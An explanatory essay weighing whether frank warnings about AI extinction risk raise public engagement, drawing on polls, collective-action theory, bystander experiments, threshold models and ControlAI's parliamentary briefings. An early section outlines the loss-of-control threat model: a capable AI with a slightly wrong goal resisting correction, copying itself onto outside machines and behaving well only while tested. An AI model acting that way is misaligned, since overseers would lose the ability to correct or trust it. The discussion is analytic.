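# Does Avoiding Hard Truths About AI Risk Weaken Public Action?

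## What the dispute is about

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Few seem to do much about it. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters at a rally that same month.

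Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think the public is passive because hardly anyone has told it how bad things could get. They say that companies reassure, politicians stay silent, and even worried scientists soften their words to sound reasonable. Others think alarm is harmful, because it makes listeners feel helpless or makes the person raising it look like a crank. Some also think the alarm is untrue and the reassurance is right.

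### Why some researchers fear losing control

Researchers call the danger at issue an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The fear starts from how developers make large AI models. They repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on a chosen measure, rather than writing out its goals by hand. They can observe how the resulting system behaves but only partly understand its inner workings. The model may have learned what they intended, or something that merely coincided with it during training, much as a pupil can learn to please an examiner without learning the subject.

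The rest of the argument applies to almost any goal. A system that acts by itself, over long stretches, to bring about some result is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computing power and access. So a capable system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to resist correction, to copy itself onto machines its owners do not run, or to behave well only while people are testing it. It would not need to hate humans to do any of this. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they might no longer be able to correct or stop it, a situation called loss of control. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that some people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

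Many researchers reject this argument. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has argued that engineers will build safe objectives into AI much as they learned to build reliable jet engines. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They also deny that intelligence leads to power as easily as the argument requires. Other researchers think the danger is possible but very unlikely.

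The dispute over how to talk about AI risk is partly separate from the dispute over how large the risk is. In a frank warning, the speaker says how grave they believe the danger is, without softening it for the audience. Such a warning can be sincere and still mistaken. Reassurance is a message that makes the danger seem smaller, whether or not the message is accurate. A researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, and says so, is being both reassuring and honest.

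### Concern, salience and engagement

The polls are puzzling partly because people treat three measurements as one. One of these is concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, as in Quinnipiac's 73 percent figure. People give up nothing by expressing concern, and the pollster has already raised the subject.

Salience is how high an issue ranks against others when people set priorities or vote. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, Sanders and Catalini (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress, compared with about 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living. The AI figure probably overstates the salience of extinction fears, because voters could name several priorities at once and some may want AI laws because of jobs or faked videos.

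Engagement is what people do about an issue, from reading and talking to petitions, protest and voting. In November 2026, for example, hundreds of people marched in London behind Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Turnout at marches understates engagement because it misses people who write to legislators or argue about the issue with relatives. Still, someone can be very worried about AI, rank it below the price of groceries and do nothing about it, without contradicting themselves.

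### Why people leave the work to others

The American economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of gap in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that benefits all its members, those who did no work enjoy it as much as those who did. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, whether or not anyone has reassured them.

Suppose a new safety rule would be worth $100 to each of a town's 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total. An hour of campaigning costs a resident $20 in lost time and trouble, and it raises the chance of getting the rule by 1 in 10,000. That hour brings the town an expected benefit of $100 (a ten-thousandth of $1 million), but the resident who campaigns can expect only one cent of it (a ten-thousandth of $100). If all 10,000 residents gave an hour, they would be certain to get the rule, and each would come out $80 ahead. But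 a resident who considers only their own gains and losses does better by staying home, and if everyone reasons that way, the town doesn't get the rule.

Olson concluded that large groups seldom get what their members want unless individuals have a separate reason to take part. That reason might be compulsion, or a benefit that only participants receive, such as the insurance some trade unions offer their members.

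On this arithmetic, better information alone adds little to a person's private incentive to act. If a frank warning convinced every resident that the rule was worth $1,000 instead of $100, the private return on an hour's work would rise from one cent to ten. Raising the stakes to extinction changes the private return less than one might expect, because the number of people involved also grows. If a person values their own survival at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use for a life saved, and an hour's campaigning lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, the private return on that hour is again one cent.

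The benefit to everybody else does change. Across some 340 million Americans, the same hour is worth $3.4 million. Someone who gives a stranger's life even a hundred-thousandth of the weight of their own would count that as $34, more than the $20 the hour costs them. Most people care about strangers more than that. This supports the case for frankness, but the listener also has to believe the one-in-a-billion figure, which means believing that the hour accomplishes something. Psychologists use the word "efficacy" for the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. A warning can convey the size of a danger without changing this belief, or can weaken it.

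### Three claims that people run together

Those who want plainer speech about AI often make three claims as if they were one:

- Reassurance lowers engagement.
- Frank warning raises engagement.
- Collective action is impossible without frank warning.

Even if reassurance lowers engagement, frank warning does not necessarily raise it. A patient whose doctor calls a lump harmless will probably skip the next appointment, but so may a patient who is told he has only months to live.

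Or suppose that frank warning works but reassurance has no effect, perhaps because nobody believes the people offering it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Reassurance from those leaders might leave the public as worried as before, while a blunt statement from an engineer who had just resigned could still move people.

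The claim about collective action is by far the strongest, because it includes the word "impossible". Residents who oppose a data centre for its noise and workers who want protection for their jobs might together win rules that also slow the most dangerous research, without ever mentioning extinction. Frank warnings could still have helped them, but would not have been necessary. It would be odder, but possible, for frank warnings to be necessary even though they lower average engagement. They might put off nine in ten listeners but bring in the few organisers a movement needs to get started.

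The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test the effects of reassurance and warning by giving people different messages and observing what they do. They need to be clear about what they are comparing, because reassurance might lower engagement compared with a frank warning but make no difference compared with silence. No such experiment can establish that collective action is impossible without frankness. Testing that claim requires looking at past movements. One clear case of collective action without frankness would disprove it, but would not disprove the weaker claim that action is much harder without frank warning.

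### What people mean by optimism

"Optimism" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it refers to a belief about the odds. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent is more optimistic than someone who puts it at 50 percent. Sometimes it describes a tone. If two people both put the chance at 10 percent, one may truthfully tell an audience that things will probably turn out fine, while the other may truthfully say that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. And sometimes it is a deliberate strategy, in which a speaker emphasizes the hopeful side because hope seems more likely to get results, whatever the speaker privately expects.

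A bleak account of the danger can easily end hopefully. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide for people who want to persuade others, compares grasping the danger to receiving a cancer diagnosis, then closes by telling readers that letters, protests and donations have a real effect. The writer may well believe this, but a campaign group also has an obvious reason to end this way, since it wants readers to act.

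The distinction between sincere optimism and optimism as a strategy matters most when people accuse each other of dishonesty. A critic may suspect a cheerful speaker of trying to soothe the audience when the speaker simply thinks the odds are good. New evidence about AI systems could change that speaker's mind, but research on what motivates audiences could not. That research is what matters to someone who has chosen optimism as a strategy. Even a speaker who uses hope strategically can be frank about the risk, for example by saying that the odds are terrible but that a treaty could still improve them.

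### How the warnings have changed

The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. For decades afterwards the idea appeared mainly in fiction and a few academic papers, and researchers who took it seriously tended to speak mildly or not at all. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a mildly worded open letter whose signers asked for research on gaining the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The same year Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

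Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whom PauseAI quotes, recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought he had come late to the subject of AI risk because he had not wanted to think about it too much. Clune was describing people who kept their views to themselves. Bengio's case is closer to avoidance, which means not seeking, discussing or dwelling on information about a danger.

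Public discussion of AI risk changed abruptly in 2023, a few months after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes them all as experts, but the letter was open to the public. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Such warnings still drew ridicule. People laughed at a White House briefing that spring when a reporter brought up a warning that everyone on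 Earth would die.

Then much of the effort went into policy. The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models. California's legislature passed a bill on the most powerful systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. People who do this work talk about evaluations, thresholds and reporting duties, and can do much of it without mentioning extinction. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy sums up these years as "we moved on", as people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That is a little unfair to Bengio and others who kept warning about the risks, but fewer people seemed to be listening.

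Blunt language came back in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the problem since the 2000s, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The next month, the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. By September 2026, employees of AI companies were speaking in similar terms. VandeHei and Allen (2026) based the headline *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* on statements from people who were still building the technology or had just left their companies.

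## The case for telling people plainly how bad the danger could be

People who want franker warnings seldom write their argument out in steps, but most of them seem to rely on something like this:

1. Avoiding a catastrophe from advanced AI will take costly action that companies and countries have to coordinate.
2. Governments will not take or enforce such action unless they come under political pressure.
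3. Enough pressure will build only if many people believe that the danger is grave and that others see it too.
4. That shared belief will not form while the people who know most about the danger soften what they say.

So informed people who think the danger is grave should say so plainly.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims about politics and psychology. Premise 1 is partly a value judgement, because someone could agree that AI might kill everyone and still think a small chance of that is worth taking to get new medicines.

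Each premise could fail. Premise 1 fails if safe AI turns out to be cheap, since companies would then build it out of self-interest, much as airlines have commercial reasons to prevent crashes. Premise 2 is open to doubt because experts have sometimes restrained themselves with little public pressure. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories largely observed it. But that halt was short and required little sacrifice, while stopping a race between some of the world's richest companies would require a great deal. Premise 3 fails if people with other grievances, such as lost jobs or noisy data centres, supply enough pressure by themselves.

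Premise 4 is the weakest as stated. People can learn about a danger from accidents, from journalists or from using the technology, and most Americans already tell pollsters they are concerned. A defender could argue instead that softened speech delays the shared belief, and that there may not be much time. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that frankness is necessary.

The argument also needs a fifth premise, that frank warnings would produce the shared belief. Even if softened speech is an obstacle to safety, plain speech may not remove it.

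### Soares on courage

Nate Soares (2025) defended something close to this fifth premise in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He published it a few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, and he also asked readers to pre-order the book.

Soares argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so if a speaker seems embarrassed to bring up extinction, they tend to treat it as an embarrassing thing to believe. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious threat that many prominent scientists recognise. In the discussion under the essay, he offered a guess about why speakers fail to notice this. People who feel uncomfortable saying something far outside the consensus may mistake their discomfort for evidence that it would go over badly. They then say something milder, or say what they really think but seem ashamed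 of it, so they never find out how people would respond if they said it plainly.

Soares's most vivid example is a dinner with an elected official, where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries: AI systems might improve themselves into a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and he thought this could begin within three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who was more worried than they sounded. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably not typical, though. Soares also reports, but does not accept, a suggestion that such officials are only telling their supporters what they want to hear.

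The second example is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology firms. Soares thought both men were treating AI as an ordinary young industry, which suggested that the warning had never reached them. He found this natural, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. Soares admits that he and his friend could each fit the episode to what they already believed, so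 it couldn't settle their disagreement.

He puts more weight on the praise his book received before publication, and he is fairly open about how he collected it. Most celebrities who got an unsolicited email didn't answer. Most people working in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though a few praised the book in private. But of about seven national security professionals the authors approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people the authors could reach through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, were also willing to endorse it. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by how respectable the endorsers were, but remained unsure whether the bill should have been blunter. The fact that bluntness worked in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

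Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem. This doesn't require rudeness, and he says a speaker can politely tell a senator that the two of them needn't agree. He approves of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He disapproves when someone who is worried about superintelligence says instead that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He also dislikes it when someone who thinks the chance of disaster is substantial argues that even a very small chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high.

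### What his readers objected to

Many readers replied, and some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worry about AI. Soares recommends answering sceptics by pointing to the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who are worried. One reader objected that other eminent people are not worried and that listeners can spot cherry-picking. Another answered that disagreement among experts is still informative, since practically no respected doctor worries about witches' curses, while a good number of leading AI researchers worry about catastrophe. That seems right, but it only justifies saying that many experts are worried, not implying that experts agree.

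The endorsements raised the same problem. Someone who had worked on the book replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if the authors had picked only the best, because "You usually just can't find cherries like those." Five strong endorsements from seven security professionals show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message. But they are poor evidence of how a typical voter or legislator would react, because the authors chose whom to approach, and people willing to read a book about extinction may be unusually open to the idea.

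Soares had suggested that people caught up in arguing whether the chance of disaster is 25 percent or 90 percent sound unsure when an official asks how bad things look. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was common. He said he knew of nobody who spoke to officials without the courage of their convictions for this reason. Soares answered that in his experience most people did, and that others at these meetings were openly surprised when somebody spoke plainly and it went well. Both men relied only on meetings they had seen or heard about.

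Shlegeris also thought Soares was confusing confidence with candour. A person can be completely candid without being very confident, for example by saying "I think this could kill everyone, and I'm unsure." The essay originally told people to share their concerns as if they were obvious. Shlegeris pointed out that this can backfire, because a listener who doesn't find the claim obvious may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, and may feel less free to object. He preferred to state the concern plainly and mention that it might sound odd. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find a claim obvious, and the sentence now tells people to remember how sensible and widely supported the key points are. The two ended up fairly close on this.

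A reader who put the chance of disaster nearer 25 percent raised a harder problem. He felt he could not honestly tell officials that the whole enterprise is ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed stop could leave the world worse off. He compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who insisted that the Shah's regime had to end without saying what should replace it. For someone like him, being frank means sounding uncertain. He can still follow the advice to be courageous by saying that he sees a one in four chance of catastrophe. But if every expert spoke frankly, the public would hear a lot of disagreement and might not reach the shared belief that premise 3 requires.

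Critics also asked who would have switched to supporting a tougher SB 1047, given that AI companies and investors were already lobbying against the mild version. Soares recalled advising the drafters to write a franker bill, which he thought would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might be colouring his memory. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much time there is and whether speaking up shifts opinion. One critic thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI systems had become more capable. Soares replied that officials had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, before much of that progress.

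### Whether to leave extinction out

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares gives four reasons why people who accept the danger should talk about it directly instead of raising other issues. People are good at detecting insincerity, and speakers tend to sound slightly off when they argue about an issue they consider secondary. Avoiding the subject is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations in Washington have gone better than attempts to steer officials towards faked videos. Solving the other problems would not solve this one, since rules against faked videos wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. And there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

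The third reason is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how audiences react. A law that makes companies label faked videos might be excellent and still leave them free to build a system nobody can control. The second reason has less evidence behind it than it seems to, since the main example is again the dinner with the elected official. Soares also says that he and Yudkowsky are "nerds to our bones" and don't claim political expertise.

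The argument about insincerity applies only to people who are hiding their main worry. A campaigner who cares mostly about jobs is honest when he talks about jobs. Soares accepts that the issues overlap and that pointing out the overlap can win support.

### The smoke-filled room

Premise 3 requires people to be worried and to know that others are worried too. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment that suggests why this might matter. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants sat in a small room filling in a questionnaire while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. After a few minutes, white smoke began to come through a vent in the wall and thickened until it filled the room.

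Of the people who sat there alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, none of whom knew what was going on, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38 percent). Of the participants who sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, 10 percent reported it.

The 38 percent is more striking than it first appears, because a group counted as reporting the smoke if any one of its three members did. If each member had acted independently, with the same 75 percent chance of reporting as a person alone, nobody would have reported it in only about 1.6 percent of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and somebody would have in the other 98 percent. There were only eight groups of three, but a drop from 98 to 38 percent is hard to attribute to chance.

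In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the experiment to explain why AI researchers were putting off work on safety. He attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Each person in the room is uneasy but doesn't want to look panicky, so each tries to seem calm while glancing at the others. Because everyone does this, each person sees a room full of calm people.

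Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. Philosophers and economists call this shared awareness common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

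Yudkowsky then argues that AI will never set off such an alarm. People will be able to dispute every sign of progress until very late, partly because even those at the front of a field misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off. The warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026 were about as loud as warnings get, and people still argue over whether to believe them. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who feels too uncertain to act should imagine a world where everyone else believes the same odds and thinks it right to act on them. If acting would feel much easier in that world, the hesitation is probably about other people and has little to do with AI.

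If no event will make the danger common knowledge, people have to do so by speaking about it. The smoke experiment supports frank warning because a person who says "that's smoke" makes it somewhat easier for everyone else to respond. Two actors who looked calm cut reporting from 75 to 10 percent, which suggests that experts who look calm in public may hold back others who are privately alarmed.

But other explanations fit the experiment too. Latané and Darley leaned towards the idea that participants took the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. If so, participants weren't hiding private alarm, and they needed someone to convince them that the smoke was dangerous. In an earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gives another cause of inaction in groups, which is that everyone hopes someone else will go first and bear the burden. Frank speech does little about that problem,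 which is close to the one Mancur Olson described and can persist even when everyone agrees about the danger.

Grace (2021), a researcher who studies forecasts about AI, accepts much of the psychology but disputes the part about alarms. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some reports say that diners were reluctant to leave before finishing or paying, though she isn't sure how well supported this is. She thinks societies usually escape dangers without any moment of common knowledge, and that shame slows this process but doesn't stop it. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by raising the problem early, which makes it less embarrassing for the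 next few.

Grace's account seems to fit the last ten years better than the idea that people are waiting for a signal, because open concern about AI has risen in stages. Frank speakers still have an important role under this account, but it undermines the strong form of premise 4.

It is also unclear how much pluralistic ignorance there is about AI. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. When Sparkman, Geiger and Weber did this for climate change in 2022, between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported the main policies, while the average guess was that 37 to 43 percent did. The Quinnipiac poll on AI reports only people's own views. The members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but would not endorse it in public look like an example of pluralistic ignorance, although they may have been worried about donors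 or party leaders, whose views they may have judged correctly. Where pluralistic ignorance does exist, publishing a poll could reduce it without anyone having to warn the public about AI.

### How one person can start a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled mathematically how people wait for each other to act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Someone with a threshold of 0 will speak up alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have spoken.

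Suppose 100 people are considering whether to say in public that AI might cause human extinction, and each will speak once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 speaks first. The person at 1 has now seen one speaker and joins in, then the person at 2 does the same after seeing two, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers, so nobody would join in. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of speakers would fall from 100 to 1. Members of the second group are almost exactly as willing to speak as those of the first, and an opinion poll would find practically no difference between them, but an observer might conclude that the second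 group doesn't care.

By the same arithmetic, a small change can also set off a cascade. If one of the two people at 2 becomes brave enough to need only one companion, all 100 speak. If the group instead has two people at 1 and nobody at 0, everyone stays silent until an outsider speaks, and then they all do. A change at a higher threshold does less to stop a cascade. If the person at 50 in the original group moves to 51, the first 50 people still speak. So a campaigner with limited time should look for people who are nearly ready to speak and have seen almost nobody else do it.

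People in real groups behave less predictably, which probably makes any single speaker less decisive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to people's behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to one changed threshold. In the stalled group, suppose each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 5 percent chance every week of speaking up on a whim. The chance that at least one of them does, which is enough to set off the rest, is then 10 percent each week and 87 percent within 20 weeks. The brave individual would have started the cascade sooner, but it was likely to start anyway. This resembles Grace's picture of concern that rises slowly without an alarm.

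The model also assumes that each new speaker makes others more willing to speak, while the other side worries most that a speaker could make them less willing. If the first speaker sounds like a crank, someone who would have spoken after one other person may decide to wait for ten respectable ones. The model works the same way whether or not the warning is true, so a false alarm could also spread.

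### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers in the British Parliament are the nearest thing to a field trial of frank warning. The group, which campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, began the briefings in late 2024 with no inside contacts. Alfour (2026), who devised its plan, explains the reasoning behind it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He believes that most of the public and most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, but that policy groups act as if the hard part were persuasion and worry too much about seeming respectable.

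Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly backed the group's statement. She counts signatures because parliamentarians are polite and hardly ever tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reported that by February 2026 the group had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff only. More than 100 parliamentarians from both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had backed the statement.

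Staff and members had told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is good evidence for Soares's suspicion that insiders underestimate what people will sign. But the statement is milder than the group's own view. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority, which is true whatever the signer thinks of the risk. It then praises the benefits of specialised AI for growth and medicine, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It doesn't ask for a ban. In meetings, García Martínez shows lawmakers the list of experts who signed the 2023 statement and lets them read the names, rather than opening with a bare claim that AI could cause extinction. This is frank about the danger, but it also relies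 on expert authority that a junior campaigner on another subject might not have.

The growth in support looks a little like Granovetter's model. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, and the next thirty or forty came steadily as the team gave more briefings. After that, each new supporter took less effort, because existing ones introduced colleagues and members could see people they trusted on the list. But she also names other causes. During the same period, sexualised deepfakes became a political issue, AI advanced quickly, the team gained practice, and more constituents wrote to their representatives. Any of these could have made support grow faster without a cascade.

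*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author from a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, gives fuller numbers. It reports 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That figure excludes people who signed without a meeting, so dividing all signatories by meetings would overstate how persuasive the briefings were. The writers declare their conflict of interest and say that ControlAI commented on a draft.

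They compare ControlAI's campaign with eight others and conclude that it is among the fastest, but one of their examples makes this less certain. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about 12 months. ControlAI signed up roughly half that number from the Commons in 16 months, with the rest of its supporters coming from the Lords and the devolved legislatures. The referendum campaign had a sympathetic press and a cause that many members already supported, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a subject that few lawmakers had thought about.

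None of these comparisons isolates the effect of frankness. Nobody gave a similar group of lawmakers an equally friendly 45-minute briefing about deepfakes, or about AI regulation in general, and then asked them to sign a comparable statement. A softer briefing might have won fewer signatures, or more. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians in her first round were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many told her they were glad to be able to ask basic questions. Some of them may have been responding to a patient explanation more than to the word "extinction". The lawmakers also chose to accept the meeting, so the fact that nearly half of them signed doesn't mean that nearly half of Parliament would.

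ControlAI could test this without much difficulty by tossing a coin before each first meeting to decide whether to open with extinction or a nearer harm. It could ask for the same signature at the end of every meeting and check a year later who had spoken in a debate. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether frightening messages persuade people, but few have involved legislators.

The briefings have shown that people can deliver a frank message and still get a hearing. The House of Lords went on to hold two debates on superintelligence, and 11 members of the Commons signed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, although Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such private members' bills very rarely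 become law. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) put the number of supporters at more than 125, barely above the May figure.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what he should do, since he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up practical steps much earlier in her meetings.

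## The case for starting with harms people can picture

Some people who accept that AI could kill everyone still think campaigners shouldn't lead with extinction. They argue that hardly anyone organises against an abstraction, but people will fight for their jobs, their children and their towns. Campaigners should therefore, in their view, start with harms to these and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover the worst dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has said publicly that he worries about the end of humanity. Waging Nonviolence (2025) remarked that one might have expected this to start a movement, but the news moved on to other stories.

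Starting with harms people can picture could also win allies who won't join a campaign about extinction. Many people think the case for extinction risk is wrong, and some suspect that it mainly helps AI companies advertise how powerful their products are. They might still join a campaign about chatbots and children.

A campaigner who takes this advice might open with jobs and bring up extinction later, or might never mention extinction. Evidence that jobs make a better opening does not show that extinction should be left out, but people on both sides tend to confuse these two claims.

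### Why extinction may be hard to take in

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction risk seriously and want voters to demand regulation, so they have little motive to play down the danger, but they have a professional interest in the idea that well-chosen messages work.

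The first reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, in psychology, reminders of death make people cling harder to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to notice a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. They suspect that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

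This may be true, but they concede that nobody has shown it directly for AI. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than they suggest. In Many Labs 4 (2022), 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments and found practically no effect.

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some AI ability doubles every three months. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first quarter may expect it to keep gaining 1 each quarter and reach 5 by the end of the year, but it will reach 16. After two years, it will reach 256 instead of the 9 they expected. A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development will therefore feel unrealistic to them. This bias is well documented, but it seems to explain why people think the danger is far off better than it explains why they do nothing about it. A warning about extinction also doesn't have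 to include a growth curve.

Finally, most people can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives, and psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But a parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues point to internet searches in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" rose along with searches about AI and suicide, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit had barely affected them. They admit that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting engagement.

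However, people may remember something better without campaigning about it. They also don't seem to worry about AI mainly for their own sake. In *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M. reported that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves than about society. The top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which are easier to picture than extinction but not especially personal.

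Millions of people campaigned against nuclear weapons, which also threatened everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this counterexample and reply that nuclear war was never abstract in the same way, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of their own cities. The distinction is reasonable, though it fits Europe better than the United States, where few people had ever been bombed.

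### What the message test measured

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages they might otherwise all rate as important.

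Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it came last in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

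The scores only compare the messages with each other. People choosing between $100, $90 and $80 wouldn't pick the $80, but they would all be glad to have it. Similarly, a message about extinction could score lower than one about jobs and still persuade many people. Since everyone saw a mixture of messages and nobody had a chance to act, the test can't show how many people any one message would move.

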